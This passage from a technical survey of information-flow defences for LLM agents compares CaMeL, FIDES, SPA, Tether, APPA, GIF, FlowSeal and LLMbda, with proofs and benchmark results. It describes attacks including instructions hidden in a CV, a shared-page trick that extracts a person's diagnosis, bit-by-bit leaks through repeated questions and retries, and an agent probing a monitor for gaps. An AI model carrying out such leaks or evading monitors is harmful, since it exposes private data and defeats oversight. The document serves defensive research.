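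Two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and *The LLMbda Calculus* explains both. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as obeying the injected instruction. The payment case is more serious. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a document says, a flow limit can block or allow the task, but it can't distinguish a genuine instruction in the document from a planted one.

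Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a newer, small model. Turning on the flow checks cut its AgentDojo completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0%, averaged across settings weighted by number of attacks. The attack success rate fell from 0.4% to zero over 949 attacks. The checks rejected about 53% of plans before they ran, usually because untrusted tool output would have fed an action that required trusted input.

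To test memory, Girrens and Wang split the same tasks into series of related requests. With the checks on, task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In two of the remaining successes, SPA had rejected the plan but the benchmark still recorded an attack. SPA's planner found and reused a stored result in 89.9% of cases where one was available, so hiding stored values did little to stop it from using its memory. The security result is less informative. Even when the planner could read stored values and the flow checks were off, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, because these attacks were not designed to lie dormant in memory.

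All of these comparisons are against an unguarded agent that works without human approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this baseline hides the main benefit of flow limits, because real agents usually ask a person before taking consequential actions. They counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini could finish without any approval. An agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. The plain loop with flow checks, which asked only when an action would break the policy, finished 35.5%, and FIDES finished 50.1%, about twice as many as the agent that always asked. These gains assume that actions that pass the security check don't need approval for other reasons, such as to catch the model's own mistakes.

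AgentDojo is also becoming too easy a security test. According to *APPA* (2026), frontier models resist its standard attacks without any defence, and its short tasks seldom test whether an agent can keep working after a blocked action. On the newer AgentThreatBench, the APPA system stopped all 720 attacks and completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks. Versions of APPA and FIDES with open policies, run as controls, completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded. Flow limits therefore still prevent a substantial amount of useful work, even in a system built to recover from blocked actions.

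### Judging commands by their effects

CaMeL, FIDES and SPA all assume that the harness can identify what each tool does. This assumption fails for coding agents, which run commands in a terminal, because one command can start a script that reads, changes and sends any number of files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and checks what it does there. It records the command's system calls (requests to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a network) and holds outgoing network requests in a local proxy until its monitor has checked them.

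Tether translates the system calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. The monitor, written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, compares these actions with the policy. If the policy permits them, Tether applies the changes to the real files and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards the copy. The monitor keeps a label for every file and one for the agent's context.

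In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent works with a sensitive inventory and a harmless status report. The agent may upload public files to an outside site, but not the inventory.

| Command | Decision | Label of the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Deny | Sensitive |

The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor that checked only the command would have to allow both or deny both. Tether denies the last one because the report's label has changed. The agent could not avoid this by copying the inventory through several temporary files, because each copy inherits the label. The agent's context stays public throughout because the model never read the inventory's contents. The agent can therefore still upload other public files, which a system with a single label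 for everything might have blocked.

System calls do not show which data a program used, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats information as having flowed from the first to the second. This can cause false alarms, but treating the files as unrelated could let a leak through.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering). Some of the runs included a harmful side task.

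| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Sistla and colleagues also gave the same policy to Claude Code's Auto Mode, which used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge each command. It caught 89.2% of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 4.7% for Tether over both benchmarks. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for edits to protected files that the task had not asked for and 7 were for contact with undeclared sites. In those 57 cases, the policy arguably worked as intended. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files even if nobody wants their contents. False alarms could still far outnumber real attacks in practice, because attacks are rare. If one run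 in a thousand were harmful, a 4.7% false alarm rate would produce about 47 false alarms for every real attack.

The perfect detection rate covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database queries, although a stricter policy could forbid such actions. They also left out attacks that break no flow rule, such as planting a bug in a file the agent is allowed to edit. They estimate that no formal monitor could evaluate 28.2% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of the LinuxArena runs, because doing so requires understanding the content.

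The Lean proofs cover the policy and the monitor's rules. Some apply to the policy language in general and show, for example, that adding a permissive rule can never override a denial and that a denied action leaves all labels unchanged. Others establish seven invariants for the policy used in the tests, including that data marked secret never enters the agent's context if the context had none at the start, and that secret data never leaves the local machine. These invariants hold from any starting state and for any number of permitted actions. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step.

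The proofs don't cover the step in which Tether translates system calls into abstract actions. If the translation misses a copy, the monitor uses the wrong label and the invariants no longer describe the real machine. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated file operations and with an AI agent that tried to get around the monitor. The agent's attacks exposed gaps in the tracing, such as a failure to handle hard links, which give one file two names. Over three versions of Tether, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero. This is good evidence that the translation works, but it comes from ten tasks in a simple test environment, so other gaps may remain.

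### Who assigns the labels?

The test results also depend on labels that the researchers supplied. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. This gave a clean test of FIDES's enforcement, but companies don't know where future attacks will appear. Sistla and colleagues set Tether's labels for each task from the task's description, without using the harmful side tasks. But they refined the shared policy by running it on the benchmarks and revising rules that blocked harmless work, so Tether would probably raise more false alarms at first on a company's new tasks.

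When a label is too permissive, the resulting failure may go unnoticed. Microsoft's release treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If the office assistant gained a tool for reading supplier invoices and nobody labelled it, hostile text in an invoice would count as trusted and could steer the assistant's actions while every check passed. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled tools as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled all their tools.

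Labels that are too strict block legitimate work. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, while noting that the real readership may be wider. In the office assistant example, this rule would let only the stranger and the payroll manager read the stranger's email. The summary draws on that email, so the monitor would block the summary from going to the finance director, even though nothing in the email needs to be kept from the director.

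Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose deriving the rules from a hazard analysis, which engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. Developers list the people an agent affects, what each person values and how the agent could harm it, then turn the most serious harms into precise rules. In their example, which involves no attacker, a user of a calendar agent adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, giving the reason for the change in the subject line.

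The analysis yields two requirements that can conflict: the agent must not reveal private details, and it must promptly tell everyone in a meeting when the meeting moves. A rule that forbids email after the agent has read the calendar would protect the appointment but also prevent the agent from telling Bob about the new time. Doshi and colleagues suggest less drastic options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or asking the user whether to include private details.

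Such rules still need labels at run time, and Doshi and colleagues propose that tools supply them. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which security hints are optional and limited. The proposal would require every tool to carry tags stating what it can do, whether its data is confidential and how far its output should be trusted. A tag could also be "unsure", in which case the agent would ask the user. Companies can probably trust the tags on their own tools, but a dishonest outside supplier could tag its output as trusted, so Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted suppliers or requiring someone to certify the tags.

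The idea was tested on a model of the calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible run of a model up to a set length. Alloy quickly found runs in which private data leaked into an email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The agent could still move a meeting and notify the people in it under the rules. The search doesn't test whether the tags are right, so a medical appointment that someone had tagged as public would pass every check and could end up in the email to Bob.

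## Can the limits be loosened without losing the guarantee?

Suppose the company's bank emails the office assistant to ask whether this month's payroll will exceed $500,000. Any truthful reply depends on the salaries, so noninterference forbids it, even if the payroll manager would be willing to answer. To allow the reply, someone has to declassify the answer, which means deliberately lowering its secrecy label. The equivalent for integrity is endorsement, which means deliberately raising the trust placed in data. The invoice payment that SPA rejected could go ahead if a clerk checked the account number against the supplier's file and marked it as trusted. Declassification and endorsement both counter label creep, but each use makes an exception to the guarantee that was proved.

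In *Declassification* (2009), Sabelfeld and Sands worry mainly that an attacker may exploit the release mechanism to extract more information than its designers intended. The paper sorts the many definitions of safe release by four questions, which the bank's email can illustrate.

| Question | A possible rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| What may the assistant release? | Only whether the total exceeds $500,000 | The reply includes the total, or the salaries |
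| Who decides? | The payroll manager | A stranger's email triggers the reply |
| Where in the system? | In one reviewed function that makes the comparison | Any part of the agent can lower the label |
| When? | Once, after the payroll is final | The bank asks again with other figures |

A rule about what may leave still gives a precise guarantee. Let f(s) be the fact that the assistant may reveal about the secret inputs s, here whether the payroll exceeds $500,000. The requirement is then that

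if f(s) = f(s′), then out(A(s, p)) = out(A(s′, p)).

Any two payroll files with totals on the same side of $500,000 must produce the same outgoing emails. The bank therefore learns only which side the total is on, and the wording of the emails can't reveal anything more about the payroll. If f has the same value for every payroll, the condition reduces to ordinary noninterference.

This guarantee doesn't cover who chose f. If the $500,000 figure comes from the email, a stranger posing as the bank can pick any figure. Robust declassification addresses this by requiring that attackers have no influence over releases. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES enforces a form of it if the policy requires trusted inputs for every consequential action but drops the check on who may read the data. A stranger's text then cannot trigger a release, but the model can still misread the manager's request and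 email the whole payroll file to the bank.

### Small answers

A system can limit what leaves the quarantined model by restricting the form of its answer. FIDES ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry, with a yes or no below a choice from a short list, and both below free text. Constrained decoding stops the model from producing anything outside the chosen type.

In the example from Costa and colleagues, the planner uses the quarantined model to check whether any recent email requests a meeting. If one does, the quarantined model puts the details in a hidden variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool unread. The writer of one of these emails can therefore change one bit of the information the planner receives. But the same person also supplies the date and the guests, so the policy must still specify whether the calendar tool accepts untrusted guests. One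 bit can also be enough to do damage. Another list in the same example offers scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email, and an attacker who can switch the choice to forwarding may not need free text.

An answer about secret data leaks at most log₂ k bits if it has k possible values, so a yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit. A series of n yes-or-no answers has 2ⁿ possible patterns, so twenty answers can single out one record among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. For example, if a payroll total is a whole number of dollars below $1,048,576, someone allowed to choose the figure it is compared with can halve the range with each question and know the exact total after twenty.

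FIDES's labels do not count answers. Joining "yes or no" with itself gives "yes or no", so a context with twenty such answers has the same label as a context with one. Capping the number of questions therefore requires a separate counter. With a cap of five, there are at most 32 possible sequences of replies. If all the totals were equally likely at the start, the questioner's best guess after five replies would have at most a 1 in 32,768 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 1,048,576 before any questions.

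That guarantee holds only if answers are counted per secret rather than per conversation. Otherwise, the questioner can start a new conversation or ask a friend to continue. A refusal that depends on the data also counts as an answer, so each reply has three possible values instead of two. The cap also limits the amount of information revealed regardless of its importance, so a single answer is enough to reveal whether a particular employee is about to be dismissed.

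The recovery system APPA uses similar restricted forms, including whole numbers within a fixed range. One number between 0 and 1,048,575 can carry as much information as twenty yes-or-no answers. *APPA* states that checking an answer's form does not make it true or safe to publish. Developers have to decide separately whether to trust the answer and who may see it.

### Recovery in place of refusal

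Reading more cannot unblock an agent, so APPA responds to a blocked call with a list of options that developers registered in advance. The agent may complete a missing earlier step, pass the data through an approved filter that removes sensitive details, do the risky reading in a separate branch of the conversation, or ask an authority for a ruling. The software searches a finite graph of these steps and finds a route whenever the registered steps contain one.

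Suppose a customer-support agent has to read a public web page of bug reports. APPA starts a child branch with a copy of the conversation and its label. The child reads the page and returns only a ticket number, plus a severity and a component name from fixed lists. APPA then discards the child's transcript. The main conversation stays trusted if the developers have decided to trust values in this form, although a hostile page could still make the child report the wrong severity. If the agent later tries to refund a customer, a manager must approve it. The approval covers only that exact refund and can be used once.

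APPA also checks a call against the label that the call would produce, not just the current one. This matters for tools that do two things in one call, such as a test tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A monitor that checked only the current label would allow this call, because the conversation contains nothing secret yet.

The agent still cannot make a release that fails the policy unless a registered authority approves that exact call, within limits the developers set. This holds even if an attacker controls everything the model reads. An approval leaves all labels unchanged, so the next such release needs another approval. *APPA* describes the guarantee as authorised and audited release, "not general noninterference". The authority can be a fixed rule, a person or a second model, and the theorem does not cover whether it decides well.

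The evaluation covered 6,600 episodes with three models on two benchmarks, AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, which has 20 long office workflows. In the 1,320 episodes with APPA's full protection on, no attack succeeded, and agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model, benchmark and prompt. Completion rates were higher on Bench-Corp, at 87% to 91%, only a few percentage points below the controls with open policies.

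Most of that performance came from the recovery routes. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks. The completion rate fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without the list of ways forward, and no attack succeeded in either case. The two FIDES configurations completed only 36% to 46%, but their policies left out several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself.

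The 1,320 episodes repeat only 44 task designs, so the absence of successes is weaker evidence than it looks. If all the episodes were independent, it would rule out a true success rate above about 0.2% with 95% confidence. With only 44 independent trials, it would rule out only rates above 6.6%. The theorem is the better reason to trust APPA, provided the tools behave as their developers declared.

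### Measuring influence

Dropping the labels of inputs that have little influence requires a way to measure that influence. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) defines one, called geometric information flow.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and it eventually produces a probability for every possible next token. GIF takes a stretch of the input, nudges its embeddings by a small random amount and asks how much the next token reveals about the nudge. In symbols, U is a random nudge with variance τ, Y is the next token, and the flow is their mutual information I(U; Y), the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so GIF works out how fast the output probabilities move when the input moves in each direction. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure that sensitivity in the different directions,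 the score is

GIF(τ) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ).

In one example, a hiring agent is told to recommend only people with five years of Python and machine-learning experience. An applicant with two years of JavaScript experience hides an instruction in their CV telling the agent to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. According to GIF, 82 bits flowed into the recommendation from the hidden instruction, 27 from the hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the text.

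Štorek and colleagues prove that the score is locally sound:

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ approaches 0.

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For small enough nudges around one particular prompt, the score therefore understates the flow by at most a negligible amount. The proof, which Lean has verified, assumes that the model responds almost linearly to such nudges. The verification covers the mathematics, not any deployed model.

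Local soundness does not give a bound for larger changes, such as replacing one word with another. For example, an assistant might reply "within budget" for any salary below $100,000. A tiny change to a salary of $40,000 barely affects the reply, so the score is close to zero. Changing the salary to $150,000 reverses the reply, and noninterference is defined by comparisons of this kind. The theorem also covers only a single next token, while an email has hundreds.

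GIF's software departs further from what its theorem covers. It estimates the scores with random probes, and can compute them on a small stand-in model when the agent's own model is closed. A stand-in with 0.6 billion parameters worked almost as well as the original models, even for an agent about 200 times larger, but the theorem then applies to the stand-in and not to the agent.

GIF detects injections well and leaks less well. Averaged over six models, it ranked a run with a violation above a run without one about 91% of the time on AgentDojo and 92% on MSB, both injection benchmarks, and 75% on AgentDAM, which tests for leaks of private data. Guessing would give 50%. The scoring used an oracle that was given the hostile or private words in advance.

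A monitor that dropped labels from inputs with low scores would therefore replace noninterference with a statement about small changes. GIF is more useful for choosing what to examine. When it highlighted the most influential passages, the small model Qwen 3 8B judged agents' actions on AgentDojo and MSB about as well as GPT-5.5 at less than 1/81 of the cost. However, a language model still made the final decision.

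### A model as the judge of release

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an agent can fail when it judges for itself what is safe to release. Letting a model decide is attractive because sensitivity often depends on meaning. In the paper's main test scenario, an agent works for Jane, who knows Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants to learn it. The agent's prompt sets out a strict procedure for checking identity and obtaining consent before it shares anything.

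Emily creates a shared page that mixes true and false entries about Mark and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent does so, leaving only the true entries. It doesn't start the consent procedure because nothing looked like a request for information, and it reveals the truth without writing anything about Mark itself. This attack extracted 75.6% of the sensitive items across the test scenarios. With the same prompt, the agent had leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% under older attacks of the kind the prompt was developed to resist.

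FlowSeal, the defence Shim and colleagues propose, moves the decision about whether to allow a write out of the agent's conversation. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing write. If the recipient is unknown and the agent has read protected records, the code sends those records and the proposed text to a separate model, which returns SAFE or BLOCKED. That model doesn't receive Emily's explanation of why the page needs tidying. With FlowSeal, the deletion attack's success rate fell to 2.3%, and leakage across all the attacks ranged from 0% to 3.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks.

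Under FlowSeal's confidentiality theorem, nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the judge wrongly answers SAFE. In practice, the protection depends mostly on the judge. In a test with another of the attacks, leakage was 0.5% with the judge and 24.9% when the system approved everything the judge would have checked. When the system blocked everything instead, the agent completed no harmless tasks, and leakage was still 1.3%, although under the theorem it should be zero. Either the model that scored the leaks made mistakes, or some information escaped by a route the theorem doesn't cover.

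A SAFE verdict is therefore evidence that a text reveals nothing, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the judge performed in tests. It isn't a proof, because nothing limits the judge's error on a text unlike those in the tests. The earlier prompt also looked strong until someone tried a new attack. Shim and colleagues designed their attacks to fool the agent, not the judge, and left prompt injection out of their study. They report that the judge sometimes misses paraphrases, and they expect that an attacker could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless.

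### Putting a bound on the risk

If the judge's error rate were known, a monitor could at least limit the risk of a policy violation. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest possible probability that a release breaks the policy, and blocks the release if that probability reaches a threshold.

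In their example, an agent uses a redaction tool to remove sensitive details from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outside supplier. A classifier gives a 90% chance that A is sensitive and a 20% chance that B is. The tool fails 10% of the time. The combined file is sensitive if B is, or if A is and the redaction failed.

| Calculation | A is sensitive and redaction fails | The combined file is sensitive |
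|---|---|---|
| Assuming independence | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2% |
| Worst case | The smaller of 0.9 and 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 30% |

With a threshold of 30%, the first calculation allows the release and the second blocks it. Assuming the worst case is safer because failures are often correlated. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, assuming independence would cut the calculated risk of failure from 10% to 1%, but a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again.

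Finding the exact worst case takes time that grows exponentially with the number of facts, so the monitor solves an easier problem. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that the easier problem's answer is never below the true worst case, though the monitor can block too much as a result. On recorded agent runs simple enough to check exactly, the approximation caught every case above the threshold and took about a quarter of a second on average. A simulation that assumed independence missed up to 40% of these cases. The researchers generated the error rates at random, so these results test the calculation but don't show how often real data leaked.

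The bound is sound only if three assumptions hold. First, the error rates must come from representative tests and include a margin that reflects the number of tests, because a tool that never fails in 100 trials could still have a failure rate of about 3%. Second, the rules for how each tool passes on sensitive data must be correct, which is hard to ensure for an agent that writes its own scripts. Third, attackers must not be able to make the tools fail more often. Solko-Breslin and colleagues take this third assumption as given. It is plausible for a classifier that reads only the company's own files, but not for a judge like FlowSeal's, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until it produces a text that the judge misreads.

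Label creep also occurs when labels are probabilities. If an agent merges twenty files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case bound for the result is 100%. Assuming independence would give 64%. In long runs that combine many sources, the bound therefore tends towards 100%, at which point the monitor blocks everything or asks a person.

### Asking a person

Human approval is the usual last resort, but people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Costa and colleagues add that attackers can manipulate the person as well as the model. If the monitor enforces approval properly, there is still a guarantee that somebody accepted each exceptional release, but no proof can show that the person understood it.

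Kolluri and colleagues try to reduce the number of requests with Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planner has access to the policies and its own label, and can predict when an action will be blocked. When it needs to read an untrusted email, it can either ask the user to endorse the email first, or read it without endorsement and ask for approval of each later action that breaks the policy. Endorsement takes one request and keeps the context trusted, so it saves the user effort if many actions follow. But it is riskier, because a user who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email may let an attacker steer every later action, whereas a mistaken approval lets through only one action.

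Prudentia has no matching shortcut for secrets, so the user approves individual calls. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether private data may leave depends too much on the situation for blanket declassification. APPA's single-use rulings are based on the same reasoning. In FlowSeal, the owner's consent instead changes the recipient's label for the relevant records, which avoids repeated requests but leaves the permission in place.

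An agent can also ask for consent too rarely. Shim and colleagues ran a test in which the requests were legitimate and the owner would have agreed if asked. FlowSeal's agent shared only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the older defences, mainly because it asked less often.

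## What has been proved, and why does it hold for any model?

The office assistant's invariant is that no secret email goes to an outside address. The language model appears in neither the invariant nor its proof. The monitor's code determines what happens after any request the model makes, whatever the reason for the request.

Researchers who verify software call this technique havoc. They let a variable take any value of its type and require the rest of the program to be correct for all of those values. When the variable is the model's output, one proof covers every model, including a replacement, a retrained model and one that a stranger's email has manipulated. The company can therefore switch models without proving anything again. The drawback is that the proof cannot assume the model behaves well. It can show that the payroll file never goes to the stranger, but not that the finance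 director ever gets a correct summary.

### Matching each step to a safe one

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies havoc to an agent's harness. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represents the model as a procedure with no body. Dafny can therefore assume only the type of the procedure's result, which lists the actions the harness can carry out, such as reading a file or calling a tool.

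The proof compares two machines. The abstract machine briefly describes safe behaviour, and the concrete machine describes what the harness does, including its bookkeeping. At each step, a machine in state s receives an action a from the model, emits an event e and moves to a new state s′. The event represents the step's effect on the outside world, and a refused action produces an event with no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy.

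The theorem requires the abstract machine to satisfy its policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. It also requires the concrete machine to refine the abstract one, which means that:

- the two machines start in corresponding states;
- whenever their states correspond and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event and a corresponding new state;
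- if the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

If these conditions hold, every step of the concrete machine satisfies its policy, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. Any run of the concrete machine starts in a state that corresponds to the abstract machine's starting state. If the states still correspond after i steps, the next concrete step has a matching abstract step on the same action, and the states correspond again afterwards. The abstract machine therefore has a run with exactly the same actions as the concrete one. The abstract machine is safe for every sequence of actions, so this run is safe, and each matching concrete step is safe too. The proof holds even if the model acts at random, remembers everything that has happened or plans far ahead, because the model contributes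 only a sequence of actions.

For the office assistant, the abstract machine might hold only a list of sent emails and a rule for which emails may be added to it. The concrete machine would also have a queue, a log and a retry counter. The proof would have to show that, whatever state these are in, the concrete machine cannot send an email that the abstract machine would not have sent.

Moon and Varshney carried out such a proof for PocketFlow, a minimal framework that runs an agent as a graph of steps. The verified interface offers four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, may call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a fixed number of steps. Dafny verified that these rules hold throughout every run, then compiled the code to Python. In tests that mixed allowed and forbidden actions, the compiled program recorded only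 allowed events.

These three rules do not track secrets. A richer policy could, because Π can refer to labels stored in the state. For example, the theorem would cover a ban on sending mail after reading payroll. It would not cover noninterference, which compares different runs, because Π applies only to the steps of a single run.

Language models wrote the specification and the proof for PocketFlow. Dafny checks the proof, but not whether the specification captures what people wanted. One test agent retrieved documents from an approved list, but the template for its specification had fields only for file reads and tool calls. When the model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be approved was then true because there were no recorded calls, and no rule covered the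 documents. Dafny accepted the result, as did three automatic checks meant to catch weak specifications, so a proof can hold for every possible model without restricting which documents the agent retrieves. When the model could not see the code, it recorded each retrieved document as a tool call, so the rule did apply.

### The same model in both runs

Noninterference requires treating the model slightly differently because it compares two runs. If the model's replies could vary arbitrarily between runs, it might propose Tuesday in one and Thursday in the other, and the outputs would differ even though no secret had reached it. The proof therefore allows any model but uses the same one in both runs. The proof represents the model as a function that takes a conversation history and gives a probability for each possible reply. Identical histories then give identical probabilities, so a secret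 can influence the replies only by getting into the history.

Garby and colleagues use this approach in LLMbda, their small language for writing agents. Their noninterference theorem holds for any model whose replies depend only on the conversation it receives. A model with a private memory would be an exception. If a provider kept notes from a secret conversation and used them in a public one, identical histories could produce different replies, and the secret would bypass the labels. Moon and Varshney's invariants would still hold in that case, because they allow for any sequence of actions, whatever the reason.

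### Two leaks in CaMeL

LLMbda is partly a response to flaws in CaMeL, whose interpreter tracks labels but has no soundness proof. CaMeL stops a program that emails "rich!" from inside a branch that depends on a secret bank balance. It does not stop this program, which is a version of Fenton's:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
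    send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

As in Fenton's original, the leak comes from an assignment that does not run. When the balance is above the threshold, CaMeL skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out.

The other leak is outside the interpreter, in the ordinary Python loop that runs each program and prompts the model for a new one if it fails. CaMeL does not track this loop, so an attacker who can influence the retries can extract a secret bit by bit from which programs the policy blocks. Error messages also pass from one attempt to the next without their labels. CaMeL censors them to limit the damage, but nobody has proved that this is enough. Garby and colleagues also found that when a program inserts an untrusted value into text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted.

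All of these are mistakes in ordinary code, and none depends on how well the model resists injections. AgentDojo's attacks do not expose them.

### Labels on conversations

In LLMbda, the conversation with the model has a label, just as values do. Four operations manage it.

| Operation | What it does | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| send | Adds a message to the conversation | The conversation takes the join of its own label and the message's |
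| recv | Gets the model's reply and runs it as code | The code runs with the conversation's label |
| fork | Runs some steps on a copy, then restores the original conversation | The original gets its old label back, and the result keeps its own |
| clear | Empties the conversation | The label drops to that of the current branch |

A programmer can build a quarantined model in a few lines of LLMbda. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy and sends a stranger's email to the model in that copy. The answer comes back labelled untrusted, while the main conversation stays trusted. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, whereas in LLMbda it is a function that programmers can use or replace.

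The rule for recv lets the theorem cover code that the model writes during a run. If the model writes a program after reading the stranger's email, everything that program computes is untrusted. The theorem makes no assumption about what a reply contains, so an attacker gains nothing by getting the model to write a particular program.

Garby and colleagues prove termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference for every LLMbda program. This means that, for any two secrets, unfinished runs could account for the whole difference in output probabilities.

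The proof uses an imaginary interpreter that skips any computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see, and puts an empty placeholder in its place. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the probabilities of the observable outputs under two different secrets, and let ω₀ and ω₁ be the same probabilities for the skipping interpreter. Skipping can never make an output less likely, because a skipped computation cannot run forever or fail a check. The skipping interpreter also never uses the secrets, so ω₀ and ω₁ must be equal. Together, these facts give

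μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁.

ω₀ sums to at most 1, so it is the common upper bound that compatibility requires. Earlier proofs for simpler languages deleted the secret parts of a program's text before the run, which is impossible if a model writes code during the run. The skipping interpreter instead deletes those parts while the program runs. It has 76 rules, and Lean has checked the whole argument.

### Raising trust without releasing secrets

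An agent that pays a bill from a file has to use the account number in the file, so LLMbda includes an endorse operation. This operation breaks noninterference for integrity by design, because it lets the file's author influence a trusted action.

A second theorem by Garby and colleagues proves that endorsement can't leak secrets. When only secrecy labels matter to the observer, the same noninterference guarantee holds whatever untrusted text an attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses. For example, endorsing a value labelled (secret, untrusted) changes its label to (secret, trusted), so a tool that blocks secrets from leaving the company still blocks this one.

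The same theorem covers declassification if we swap the two halves of the label. A program could then release a secret, such as whether payroll exceeds $500,000, without letting untrusted text influence trusted results. The theorem protects one half of the label while the program loosens the other, so it does not cover a program that loosens both.

An endorsed value is also never more trusted than the code that endorses it. If the model writes a program after reading a stranger's email, endorsement has no effect in that program. An attacker could get around this if an earlier step had endorsed the email, because the model's program would then run as trusted and could endorse anything. One proposed remedy marks every endorsed value and refuses to endorse it a second time. Another endorses only values from a short fixed list. The theorems still hold with either remedy, but Garby and colleagues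 have not yet proved how much protection they add.

### Running the language that was proved secure

Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean, and the same program calls the model, so the theorems apply to the software that actually runs as well as to the language. A Lean function always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model does not, so the interpreter takes an extra input that works like a book containing one reply for every conversation the program might have. Lean has checked that if the replies in the book are random, with the model's own probabilities, the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities that the noninterference theorem describes. In a live run, the interpreter gets each reply from the model when it is needed.

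One example program asks a model to toss a coin twice, with a 30% chance of heads each time, and counts the heads. Adding up the probabilities of the possible conversations gives a 49% chance of no heads, 42% of one and 9% of two. Running the interpreter with random books gives the same figures.

Garby and colleagues then built an agent in LLMbda, called Randori, that avoids CaMeL's retry leak. Randori first tests its program on made-up data, using tools that change nothing, and rewrites the program until it works. It then writes a final program, which runs once on the real account. Errors in the tests cannot reveal anything about that account because the tests never use it. But Randori cannot recover if the final program fails.

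Randori was tested on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, with nine attacks on each task and three repetitions of each attack. That makes 432 attacked runs per model, or 1,296 across three models.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 63.4% | 0 of 432 |
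| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 60.2% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 56.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, no checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, no checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, with checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, with checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

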